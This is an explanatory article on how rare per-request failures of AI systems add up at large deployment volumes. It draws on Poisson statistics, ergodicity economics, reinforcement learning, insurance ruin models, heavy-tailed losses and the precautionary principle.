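# Rare per-request failures in AI systems deployed at large scale

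## From a failure rate to a number of failures

A rare per-request failure is an error that an AI system makes on a very small share of its inputs, such as one in a million or one in a billion. A hospital that runs a model on forty scans a day would wait about 68 years, on average, for a one-in-a-million error. The largest chat services answer billions of messages a day, so the same error occurs thousands of times daily. The model can be equally reliable in both places and differ only in the number of requests it receives. Researchers try to estimate how much harm these failures add up to and how much of it a developer can foresee. They draw on the statistics of rare events, insurance, and reliability engineering, which has long dealt with the same questions for machines and software.

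### The terms

A request is one input to a deployed AI system and the response or action it produces. A session is a series of requests that share a context, such as a conversation or the steps of an agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions without a person prompting each one. The volume, N, is the number of requests a service handles in a stated period. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a request from a stated distribution produces a stated kind of failure.

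Without the two "stated"s, one of which specifies the kind of failure, p is close to meaningless. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) follows the engineering convention of counting "any deviation from expected performance" as failure, but adds that what this means differs between domains. A lender's model can approve an unqualified applicant or reject a qualified one. These failures have separate rates, and a stricter threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other. Similarly, a chatbot can answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. The claim "This model fails once in 100,000 requests" therefore can't be checked without knowing which kind of failure it counts.

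The distribution of requests matters as much. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which reports what people do with ChatGPT, covers only accounts that individuals manage. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so OpenAI says it "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of a service's requests are ordinary chat, which fails once in a billion, and 5% are coding work, which fails once in ten million. The overall rate is the weighted average, 0.95 × 10^−9 + 0.05 × 10^−7, or about 6 × 10^−9. Somebody who measured p on chat alone would underestimate the overall rate by a factor of about six, even if their measurement was accurate for chat.

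Attackers increase the failure rate. Mishra and colleagues separate intentional failures, which an adversary causes, from unintentional ones. If one request in ten million comes from an attacker whose method works one time in ten, those requests alone add 10^−8 to p, which is ten times the whole chat rate in the example.

Failures should have a separate rate for each grade of severity, meaning the amount of harm they do. For example, a trivial error might cost a dollar and happen once in 10,000 requests, while a grave one might cost ten million dollars and happen once in ten billion. Over a billion requests, the expected cost of the trivial error is $100,000. The grave error has only about a 10% chance of happening, but its expected cost is $1 million. A single rate for both would depend almost entirely on the trivial error, even though the grave one has the larger expected cost.

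### From p to a count, and to the chance of any

The expected number of failures is Np. If each request scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it does not, its average score is p. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected total for N requests is Np. This holds even if the failures are not independent.

The chance of at least one failure does need independence. A single request goes well with probability 1 − p. If requests fail independently, all N go well with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, which turns (1 − p)^N into e^(−Np) and the chance of any failure into

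1 − e^(−Np).

The approximation is very accurate at these scales. The first term it drops from the exponent is Np²/2, which is 0.0005 for a billion requests at a failure rate of one in a million. The approximation depends on p and N only through their product, so if a model becomes ten times as reliable while its traffic grows tenfold, the chance of at least one failure stays about the same. That chance is roughly Np when Np is well below 1, and above 99% when Np reaches 5.

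The same reasoning gives the probability of any number of failures, not only zero. When many requests each have a small, independent chance of failing, the number of failures closely approximates a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k failures is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, with λ = Np. The variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation is √λ. With λ = 1,000, the standard deviation is about 32, and nearly every day has between 900 and 1,100 failures. With λ = 1, the count varies much more relative to its mean, and 37% of days have no failures, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more.

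For a service with a billion requests a day, three failure rates work out as follows.

| Failure rate p | Expected failures a day | Chance of any in a day | Average time between failures | Expected failures a year | Chance of any in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 1,000 | near certain | 86 seconds | 365,000 | near certain |
| 10^−9 | 1 | 63% | 1 day | 365 | near certain |
| 10^−12 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 2.7 years | 0.365 | 31% |

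The bottom row is the least intuitive. At a rate of one failure in a trillion requests, a failure is very unlikely on any given day, but the chance of at least one over a year is almost one in three. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the operator would need a rate under about 3 in 10^14.

Engineers often quote the mean time between failures (MTBF) instead of the failure rate, and Mishra and colleagues apply this measure to AI. For a request-driven service, the MTBF is one divided by the product of p and the number of requests per unit of time. It therefore shrinks as a product becomes more popular, even if the model doesn't change.

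People also describe reliability by counting "nines". A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three nines, which is a failure rate of 10^−3; six nines is 10^−6, the top row of the table. Each additional nine divides the number of failures by ten, so when traffic grows tenfold, a system needs one more nine to keep that number the same. In computing, however, nines more often describe availability, the share of time that a service is up. Five nines of availability allow about five minutes of downtime a year, but a service can be up and still give wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues test their framework on status data from platforms such as OpenAI. Status data are good for counting outages, but an answer that recommends a fatal dose of a drug would count as normal operation.

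### How large N is

A billion requests a day is now a low figure for the biggest services. OpenAI's Japanese summary of its September 29 developer conference, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), puts its total users at 1.2 billion. Engadget's live report from the event, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), reports that chief executive Sam Altman gave the same number for weekly ChatGPT users.

The available daily message counts are older. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count* reports that OpenAI put the figure at more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, about 29,000 a second, up from 1 billion a day in December 2024. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a digest of a study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, dates that level to mid-2025. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, relaying CNBC, reports that the company claimed more than 3 billion a day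 when ChatGPT had about 700 million users.

Three billion messages a day from 700 million weekly users is a little over four per user. If 1.2 billion users write as often, ChatGPT now receives around 5 billion messages a day. This extrapolation could be too low or too high. In a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, which would raise the total. A large intake of new users, who write less, would lower it. At 5 billion messages a day, the one-in-a-billion failure happens about five times a day, and the one-in-a-trillion failure has an 84% chance of happening at least once within the year.

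Google mostly reports its developer traffic in tokens, the word-pieces in which language models read and write. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Google (2025) gave 7 billion tokens a minute through its API, the channel by which other companies' software calls its models. A year later the figure was nearly 32 billion, up 40% in three months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. (The nearest figure for OpenAI's API is a year old: 6 billion tokens a minute, which OpenAI (2025) gave at its previous developer conference.)

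Converting tokens to requests requires guessing how many tokens each request uses. Google's 32 billion tokens a minute is about 46 trillion a day, which would be 46 billion requests at 1,000 tokens each or 4.6 billion at 10,000. One Google figure counts requests directly. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports more than 50 billion visual searches a month, or about 1.6 billion a day.

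None of these figures includes the actions of agents, and this omission is becoming more important. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes Dots, agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, which keep working after the conversation ends and can hand parts of a task to sub-agents. One instruction might lead to hundreds of actions within a day. If each action is a request, N can rise steeply even if the number of messages stays the same.

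Agents also increase the gap between the failure rate per request and the failure rate per session. If each step fails independently with the same probability p, a session of n steps contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a rate of one in 10,000 per step, about one in fifty 200-step sessions contains a failure. Two developers could therefore correctly report different failure rates for the same system, one giving 0.01% per step and the other about 2% per session.

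### One rate, three questions

A person who asks whether a given p is acceptable may want to know how many failures there will be, whether there will be any, or how bad the worst day will be. The same p can be acceptable by one of these measures and unacceptable by another, and which measure matters depends largely on whether the failure is recoverable.

A recoverable failure is one that somebody can notice and undo without too much effort or expense, as when a developer reverts a bad code change or a shop refunds a double charge. For these failures, an operator mostly needs the expected number, Np, because a thousand refunds cost about a thousand times as much as one. An irreversible failure does harm that nobody can undo, such as making a secret public or giving a patient the wrong dose. For these, the probability of at least one failure matters more. In the extreme case, which risk theory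 calls ruin, one failure is enough to put a firm out of business, so the expected number of further failures doesn't matter to that firm.

Whether a failure is recoverable depends partly on the system around the model. A deleted database can be restored if there is a backup and somebody notices in time. Mishra and colleagues divide the engineering in a similar way, between reliability work before release, which prevents failures, and resilience work afterwards, which helps the system recover from them. Resilience work does little for a failure that is already irreversible when someone finds it.

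An operator can instead require a person to approve dangerous steps. Shivam reports that users of Dots can require confirmation before certain actions. Reviewers also miss some bad actions, and one who catches 99 in 100 adds two nines. That is a large improvement for a small firm, but at a billion actions a day with an original failure rate of one in a million, ten bad actions would still get through daily.

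Under a Poisson distribution with an average of 1,000 failures a day, the worst day of a year would bring about 1,095, less than 10% above the average. A support team with room for 1,100 cases a day would very rarely run short. With an average of one failure a day, the worst day of a year would most likely bring five, and only about one year in five would contain a day with six or more. All of these estimates depend on two assumptions.

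### A constant rate and independent failures

The first assumption is that p stays the same. The formulas still hold if each request has its own small probability of failing, with the sum of those probabilities replacing Np. But the estimate becomes unreliable if the average changes over time and the operator keeps using the old one. Mishra and colleagues point to drift, in which the inputs change until a model does worse on them. For example, a model that judges the mood of social media posts may misread new slang. Updates also change the rate, ideally lowering it, and Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work that models AI reliability with both fixed and decreasing failure rates.

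A brief rise in the failure rate can account for most of a year's expected failures. The service in the bottom row of the table receives a billion requests a day and fails on one in a trillion. If a bad update multiplied that rate by 100 for one week before the developer withdrew it, the expected number of failures would be 0.7 for that week and 0.358 for the other 358 days combined. The chance of at least one failure in the year would rise from 31% to 65%, and an annual test might well miss the bad week.

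The other assumption is that failures are independent. The expected number of failures does not depend on this assumption, but the chance of at least one failure and the number of failures on the worst day do. Suppose one service has 1,000 failures every day, while another with the same traffic has 365,000 failures in one afternoon because of a shared fault and none for the rest of the year. Both have a yearly failure rate of one in a million.

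## Ergodicity economics and the difference between averaging over users and over time

A failure rate can also hide how failures affect one user over time. Suppose a thousand firms each give an AI agent one task. The average change in their capital is an ensemble average, an average over many parallel cases. If one firm instead gives the agent a thousand tasks in a row, its average change per task is a time average. A process is ergodic when the two averages are equal in the long run. Ergodicity economics, a research programme that grew out of physicist Ole Peters's work, concerns decisions for which they differ.

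### A favourable bet that impoverishes most players

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) gives the standard example. A player starts with $1 and tosses a fair coin. Heads raises her wealth by 50%, tails lowers it by 40%, and she stakes everything again on the next toss. Her expected gain is 5% a toss. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are $2.25, $0.90, $0.90 and $0.36. Their mean is $1.10, in line with the expected gain, but three of the four results are losses.

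One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long game heads and tails come up about equally often, so the typical player's wealth shrinks by a factor of √0.9, or about 0.95, with every toss. After 100 tosses, mean wealth is about $131 and median wealth is about half a cent. Only 14% of players are ahead, and a few of them have won enough to keep the mean growing.

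Peters and Gell-Mann look for a quantity whose ensemble and time averages are equal. For this coin, it is the change in the logarithm of wealth, because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition. The average change is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053 per toss, and nearly every player who keeps playing long enough will average close to that. Peters and Gell-Mann propose that a rational person maximises this long-run growth rate instead of expected wealth. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) claims that careful attention to ergodicity resolves many puzzles in economics.

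The player can accept the bet but stake only part of her wealth. If she stakes half each time, a head and a tail together multiply her wealth by 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so she typically breaks even. If she stakes a quarter, she typically gains about 0.6% a toss. Her expected wealth, however, is always highest when she stakes everything.

### An agent with access to a firm's capital

Suppose that each task a firm delegates to an agent adds 0.1% to its capital, but one task in a thousand goes wrong and destroys 70% of it. The expected change per task is 0.999 × 0.1% − 0.001 × 70%, a gain of about 0.03%. The average change in the logarithm of capital is 0.999 × ln 1.001 + 0.001 × ln 0.3, a loss of about 0.02%. After 10,000 tasks, the mean across firms is about 20 times the starting capital, while the typical firm has had ten failures and holds about 13% of what it started with.

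Most of that mean comes from the about 1% of firms that have had three failures or fewer, which own about 65% of all the capital. Two-thirds of firms have lost money, but someone who looked only at the average return would think the agent was a great success.

The gap between the two averages depends on how much of its capital a firm loses in one failure. The table gives the highest failure rate at which delegation is still profitable, if each successful task adds 0.1% to the firm's capital.

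| Capital lost in a failure | Limit judged by expected gain | Limit judged by long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 |
| 10% | 1 in 101 | 1 in 106 |
| 70% | 1 in 701 | 1 in 1,206 |
| 99% | 1 in 991 | 1 in 4,608 |

For losses of up to about a tenth of capital, the firm can safely use the ordinary average. As the loss approaches 100%, the acceptable failure rate falls to zero under the growth criterion but is still about one in 1,000 under expected gain.

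Limiting the damage may be easier than making the agent more reliable. If narrower permissions cut the loss from each failure from 70% to 50% of capital and the failure rate stayed the same, the typical firm would hold about 21 times its starting capital after 10,000 tasks.

Firms could also share the risk. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that an expected value can be relevant to members of a large group that pools its resources. If a thousand firms split their gains and losses equally after every task, each would grow by nearly the expected 0.03%. Insurance works in a similar way. But pooling helps only if the agents fail at different times, and a bad update to a model that all the firms use would affect them all at once.

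### Which AI failures compound

The argument holds only if losses compound along one path. Peters and Gell-Mann contrast the coin with an additive version, in which heads pays 50 cents and tails costs 40, whatever the player owns. In that version, one player's long-run average gain per toss equals the expected gain of 5 cents.

For a provider, the costs of most per-request failures add up, since one refund doesn't change the size of the next. Expected cost is therefore a good guide, and recent work on language models uses it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies request volume by an estimated failure rate. *RADE* (2026), a framework for comparing deployed systems, calculates an expected cost per request from the per-request probability of each kind of failure.

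The provider's average is much less informative for the user who is harmed. Someone who sends four messages a day has about a 0.15% chance each year of encountering a one-in-a-million failure. If the failure costs $100, the average loss is 15 cents a year, but about one user in 700 loses $100 and the rest lose nothing. The process is technically ergodic, since a user who wrote for long enough would average one failure per million messages, but sending a million messages at four a day would take nearly 700 years.

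Losses compound when each one shrinks the base on which later gains depend. This happens when an agent trades with a firm's own money, and it might happen when a coding agent damages software it will later build on. A provider's losses also compound if each scandal drives away a share of its customers, but the table suggests that the correction is negligible if that share is 1%.

Even when losses compound, they may take a long time to affect a typical firm. In the example of the firms, just over half have had no failure after 692 tasks, and those firms have doubled their capital. The long-run decline shows only over thousands of tasks. If the agent failed once in a billion tasks, a firm would need to delegate about a billion tasks before the time average described its experience. Large providers handle that many requests in a day, but their losses mostly add rather than compound. A single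 firm whose losses do compound will rarely delegate so many tasks, so the argument matters most for failures that are fairly common and very costly.

No published work appears to apply ergodicity economics to individual wrong or harmful answers from language models. The closest is probably *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), by St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues at Microsoft, which is about the cost of computing the answers. They found that a few very long requests hold up many short ones. In a peak hour of production traffic, the median wait for the first token was 5.9 times what it would have been without this interference. Serving requests of different lengths on separate machines roughly halved the number of chips needed.

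St. Amant and colleagues cite Peters and treat the skewed distribution of request sizes as a sign of non-ergodicity. But skew alone doesn't imply non-ergodicity, because independent request sizes with a finite mean average out over time, however skewed they are. Their argument is better suited to another case they describe, in which one huge request exhausts a machine's memory and crashes it before the sizes can average out.

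### The dispute with economists

Economists usually analyse risky choices with expected utility theory. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much a person values it, and recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Peters argues that this theory assumes ergodicity without acknowledging it. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, disagree. Expected utility theory applies to a choice that one person makes once, and the average can be a sensible guide even if nobody receives it. The theory can also explain why a player would decline to stake everything on the coin. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, doing so lowers her expected utility by 0.053 a toss.

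Doctor and colleagues also describe a case in which choosing the process with the higher growth rate is a terrible decision. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round and leaves a tiny fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by ten with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. B offers a better than 99.9% chance of $10 million, and almost everyone would choose it. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's rare loss is so large on a logarithmic scale that it outweighs the likely gains.

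The example works because three rounds are far too few for a one-in-10,000 event to appear on a typical path. Peters and Gell-Mann concede that their methods give little insight into gambles that happen only once, but they don't settle how many repetitions are enough. That is a serious gap when failures are rare.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, objects instead that the programme has produced almost no testable predictions. He compares its growth criterion with expected utility theory on a problem both can solve, how much of an investor's wealth to put into a risky asset. Let μ be the asset's expected return, r the safe return and σ the volatility. The best fraction to invest is (μ − r)/σ² under the growth criterion and (μ − r)/(γσ²) under a common form of expected utility theory, where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The two are equal when γ = 1, which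 is logarithmic utility. If μ − r is 5% and σ is 20%, the growth criterion implies that every investor should borrow to invest 125% of their wealth, while expected utility theory implies that an investor with γ = 5 should invest 25%.

Toda then adds wages and spending over a three-period life. Standard theory can still produce a prediction, but he sees no sign that ergodicity economics can. He also points out that growth-rate maximisation goes back at least to work by Kelly and Latané in the 1950s.

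Peters and his colleagues argue that their approach explains what utility theory takes as given. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Adamou extend the translation between the two theories by matching each way wealth can grow with a suitable utility function. On this view, a person facing the coin toss behaves as if she had logarithmic utility because her wealth compounds, whatever her temperament.

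Peters also co-wrote *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023), a response to two other critics, Ford and Kay. They had argued that the theory works only when no measurable uncertainty remains, and that its results are then identical to those of a version of expected utility theory. The reply maintains that uncertainty is large where the model operates, and that laboratory experiments can distinguish between the two theories.

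One such experiment is by Meder and colleagues (2021). Doctor and colleagues describe its design from a preprint. Each participant went through two conditions. In each, they started with about $150 and made 312 choices between pairs of fifty-fifty gambles. The gambles added or subtracted money in one condition and multiplied the participant's wealth in the other. At the end of each condition, the experimenters picked ten choices at random and played them out for real money. Ergodicity economics predicts that people will act as if their utility were linear in the additive condition and logarithmic in the multiplicative one. Participants were indeed more averse to risk when gambles multiplied their wealth, and no single utility function fitted both conditions.

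Doctor and colleagues doubt that this counts against expected utility theory. Participants received only the final payout, so the theory should apply to that payout and not to each choice. Nobody could have worked out the odds of the final payout during the experiment, and those odds were harder to judge when gains and losses compounded. People tend to be more cautious when they don't know the odds, which could produce the same result. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people respond to compounding but weak evidence about why they do.

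Much of this dispute makes no difference to the firm with the agent, because a manager with logarithmic utility and one who maximises long-run growth would both turn the agent down. They would disagree about whether a more cautious manager is making a mistake. If caution varies as much as Toda's formula allows, some firms could reasonably insist on lower failure rates than the growth column of the table permits.

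### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect rewards, usually by maximising the expected total. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a delivery robot to explain how this can go wrong. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where somebody has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always goes through the crowd will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

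Ordinary expected value can justify this robot taking the safe route if it is calculated over enough trips. If every trip after the robot's destruction counts as zero, the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips. The coin is a harder case because staking everything maximises expected wealth however long the game lasts.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), Baumann, Peters and others applied PPO, a widely used training algorithm, to the coin game and let the agent choose what fraction to stake. The agent did better than a player who stakes everything, but still ended with less than it started with. They then used the data to estimate a transformation that serves the same purpose as the logarithm, and an agent trained on changes in the transformed total learned to win.

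*Beyond expected value* (2025) instead adds an estimate of long-run growth to the usual objective. Another method repeats the same choice many times within one training episode, so the agent learns from the compounded result. Both also beat standard training on the coin. But Baumann and colleagues caution that researchers have tried all these methods only in simple environments, such as a simulated lunar lander, and have no good measure of how non-ergodic the usual benchmarks are.

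A changing environment can also break the link between the two averages, which is a problem for continual reinforcement learning, where an agent keeps adapting after deployment. Rojas and Lee (2025, *Ergodic Risk Measures*) ask how such an agent should assess risk. One common approach measures the risk of the total reward at a fixed end date, but an agent that never stops has no such date. Another requires that the agent never reverse its ranking of two risks as it learns more, which defeats the purpose of adapting. Rojas and Lee propose measures that the agent can calculate from recent experience and revise freely. They call these measures ergodic because the distant past stops mattering, and they mention Peters's work only as a parallel.

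Rojas and Lee tested the idea with expected shortfall, the average result across a chosen percentage of the worst cases. The agent could stay in a blue state, which gave a reward of about −1.0 or −0.2 with equal probability, or a red state, which gave about −0.7. Blue has a better average than red, but its worst results are worse. They first had the agent optimise the worst 90% of results and then, after 50,000 steps, the worst 10%. It moved from blue to red, as they had hoped. In another test they changed the rewards twice, and the agent found the better state each time.

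Both tests have only two states, and the agent can always move between them. Rojas and Lee's theory similarly assumes that an agent learning how to act can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a delivery robot that can be destroyed, because a destroyed robot can't return to its earlier states.

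## Risk of ruin and heavy-tailed losses

The destroyed robot is an example of ruin, a loss after which a person, firm or system cannot continue. The likelihood of ruin depends on how often the risk arises and how large a single loss can be. One large failure can bankrupt a firm that has survived thousands of small ones.

### Surviving repeated exposure

Suppose a system that has survived so far has a probability q of ruin in each period, called the hazard rate. If q is constant, the chance of surviving T periods is (1 − q)^T, which tends to zero as T grows. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of surviving is 37% over 100 years and 0.7% over 500 years.

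A user of an AI service faces a small risk with every request. Someone who sends 20 requests a day for ten years sends about 73,000. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of doing irreversible harm, the chance of harm over the decade is about 7%. The failure rate would have to be under about one in 73 million to bring that chance below one in 1,000.

Something can have a chance of surviving forever only if its hazard, the chance of failure in a given year, falls fast enough. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) considers what it would take to preserve something indefinitely, such as the data on a hard drive. If qₙ is the hazard in year n, the chance of surviving every year is the product (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…, which for small hazards is close to e^−(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + …). This stays above zero only if the hazards have a finite sum. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls steadily,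 halving every five years, the sum is about 7.7% and the chance of never failing is about 92.5%.

A hazard can also fall too slowly to prevent eventual ruin. If it is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum is infinite and ruin is certain. But the chance of survival would take roughly 10^30 years to drop to one half, so in practice the hazard over the next few decades matters more than the limit.

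An AI service's traffic can grow faster than its reliability improves. If traffic doubled every year and the developer cut the per-request rate of ruinous failures by 40% a year, the yearly hazard would still grow by 20% each year.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same condition to human civilisation, with a hazard that depends on the level of technology. They point out that if technological progress stops and the hazard stays at any constant level above zero, catastrophe is still certain eventually. Faster progress can therefore lower the total risk by shortening the time spent at dangerous levels of technology, but only if more advanced technology is eventually safer. They accept that their simplest model gives no reason to expect that.

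*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) follows earlier work in separating state risk, which builds up with time spent at a given level of AI capability, from step risk, which comes with each gain in capability. Slower research adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. The paper's reference scenario has a cumulative hazard of ln 4 (about 1.39), which means a 75% probability of catastrophe. This hazard is a judgement rather than a measurement. The distinction between state and step risk is also useful for ordinary deployments, where keeping an old model in service adds a little risk with every request and replacing it risks a bad update.

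### An insurer's reserves

Insurers have a standard model of ruin, which the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced in 1903 and Harald Cramér later developed. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, an insurer starts with reserves u and collects premiums at a constant rate c. Claims arrive at random, on average λ a year, and their sizes Y₁, Y₂, … are independent with mean μ. If N(t) claims have arrived by time t, the reserves are

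u + ct − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)).

Ruin happens when an insurer's reserves first drop below zero. The model also describes an AI provider if revenue replaces premiums and the costs of failures replace claims.

If premiums are lower than expected claims, ruin is certain whatever the starting reserves, as *Computation of ruin probabilities for general discrete-time Markov models* (2013) notes. The insurer therefore needs the premium rate c to exceed the expected claims rate λμ, and the percentage excess is called the safety loading. Even with a positive loading, a run of bad luck can use up the reserves.

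How much the reserves help depends on the tail of the claims, meaning how fast claims become less likely as their size grows. With light tails, the probability of a claim falls at least exponentially with its size, and the probability of ruin is at most e^(−Ru), where R is the positive solution of λ(E[e^(RY)] − 1) = cR and E denotes the average over claim sizes. Higher premiums increase R.

Suppose claim sizes follow an exponential distribution and the safety loading is 20%. Then R is 1/(6μ). With reserves of 30 average claims, the probability of ruin is at most e^−5, or about 0.7%, and doubling the reserves lowers this bound to 0.005%. *On multivariate modifications of Cramer Lundberg risk model with constant intensities* (2018) explains how to use the bound in reverse, by choosing an acceptable probability of ruin and working out the premium. For a limit of 1% and reserves of 30 average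 claims, the loading must be about 18%.

This method fails for heavy-tailed claims, because E[e^(RY)] is then infinite for every positive R. When a well-funded insurer with light-tailed claims fails, the cause is usually a long series of somewhat bad claims, whereas with heavy tails it is usually one huge claim. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) calls this "the principle of a single big jump". For a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, the chance that the sum of several claims exceeds a very high level is almost the same as the chance that the largest claim alone exceeds it.

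For large reserves, the probability of ruin in the heavy-tailed case is close to

λ/(c − λμ) × ∫ᵤ^∞ P(Y > z) dz,

a result that *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) sets beside the exponential one. The integral is the expected part of a claim that lies above u. Suppose the loading is again 20%, but claims are such that doubling the size divides the chance of exceeding it by four. Reserves of 300 average claims then leave about a 0.4% chance of ruin, and doubling them only halves it. With exponential claims, 32 average claims would have been enough for the same safety.

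### Value at risk, expected shortfall and the tail exponent

Value at risk is the loss that only a stated share of cases exceed. For example, if 1% of failures cost more than $1 million, the 99% value at risk is $1 million. Expected shortfall is the average loss in that worst 1%. Two services can have the same value at risk even if the worst 1% of failures average $1.2 million at one and $50 million at the other, so value at risk alone can hide the losses that cause ruin.

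The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α for any x above the minimum loss m. The tail exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower α means a heavier tail. The 99% value at risk is m × 100^(1/α). Expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times the value at risk if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The table gives the results for failures that cost at least $1,000 each.

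| Tail exponent α | Average loss | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,500 | $4,600 | $7,000 | 5% |
| 2 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | $3,000 | $21,500 | $65,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | $66,000 | $720,000 | 66% |
| 0.8 | infinite | $316,000 | infinite | undefined |

When α is just above 1, the average of past losses usually underestimates the true average. At α = 1.1, the true average is $11,000, but a typical sample of 1,000 failures averages about $6,000, and a typical sample of a million still averages about $8,400. Around nine samples in ten fall below the true average because most samples lack the very rare losses that account for much of it. When α is below 1, the true average is infinite. At α = 0.8, collecting ten times as many failures typically raises the sample average by about 80%.

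Exponents this low occur in estimates from real data. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) uses a 2004 study by Moscadelli of operational losses, such as those from fraud and system breakdowns. The fitted distributions for six business lines had infinite means. The paper acknowledges continuing debate about whether infinite-mean models are relevant in practice. An obvious objection is that nobody can lose an infinite amount of money.

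A cap on losses makes the average loss finite, but the average then depends on the cap. At α = 0.8, the average is about $75,000 if no failure can cost more than $1 billion, and about $122,000 if the cap is $10 billion. A company that has never had a loss near either cap can't tell from its own records which average is right.

Pooling can backfire when losses have very heavy tails. If n firms equally share independent Pareto losses with tail index α, each firm's chance of a very large bill changes by a factor of about n^(1−α). For 100 firms, that chance falls to a hundredth at α = 2 but rises by a factor of 2.5 at α = 0.8, because each firm now pays part of every other firm's disasters. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) proves that spreading exposure more widely across infinite-mean Pareto losses raises the probability of a large total loss.

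*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers of AI agents could face this problem if developers make little effort to control extreme risks. Insurers would have trouble well before the mean became infinite, because more variable losses require more capital even if the expected loss is the same. The paper does not estimate α from insurance claims, and its value for any particular insurer would depend heavily on which losses the policies covered.

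### Estimating rate and severity separately

Developers can estimate the failure rate from all failures, most of which are small, but when losses are heavy-tailed, the average severity depends on the few largest. The failure rate is also much easier to transfer between settings than the average severity. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers can't price an agent's liability by knowing which model it uses, because the same model causes different losses for different customers, tasks and assets.

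Lowering the failure rate may therefore reduce losses only slightly. At α = 1.1, eliminating the cheapest half of all failures would cut the expected loss by only 6%. Instead capping the loss from any failure at $100,000, for instance with a spending limit, would affect only 0.6% of failures but cut the expected loss by 57%.

### The argument for precaution

Caps like this are possible only if someone can limit the damage. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that when an action could cause a failure that spreads through a whole system and destroys it, society should forbid the action unless its safety is nearly certain, rather than weigh costs against benefits. The paper places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action.

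They argue first that a person who accepts a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one, and that after enough of these risks ruin is nearly certain. They also claim that ruin does infinite harm because it is permanent, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. They add that experience is no guide, because evidence of ruin arrives too late to use. Finally, they argue that scepticism about the risk models should make people more cautious, since greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more probable.

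Taleb and colleagues limit the precautionary principle to harms that are both heavy-tailed and systemic. They would apply it to genetically modified crops, which they think can spread uncontrollably, but not to small-scale nuclear power, where damage can stay local. Someone who thought the harm from a modified crop would stay local could accept the principle and still allow the crop.

The repetition argument is sound if the hazard stays roughly constant, but Taleb and colleagues go too far in concluding that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable. With the falling hazard in the earlier example, the system has a 92.5% chance of never failing.

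If ruin is infinitely bad, a one-in-ten chance of it and a one-in-a-trillion chance both have infinite expected harm, so comparing expected harm gives no reason to prefer the safer option.

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that almost everything carries some tiny chance of ruin. In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the principle are incoherent, because regulation creates risks of its own and so the principle forbids the measures it demands. For example, a government that banned an AI system for designing vaccines, in case somebody used it to design a pathogen, might leave the population more exposed to a natural pandemic.

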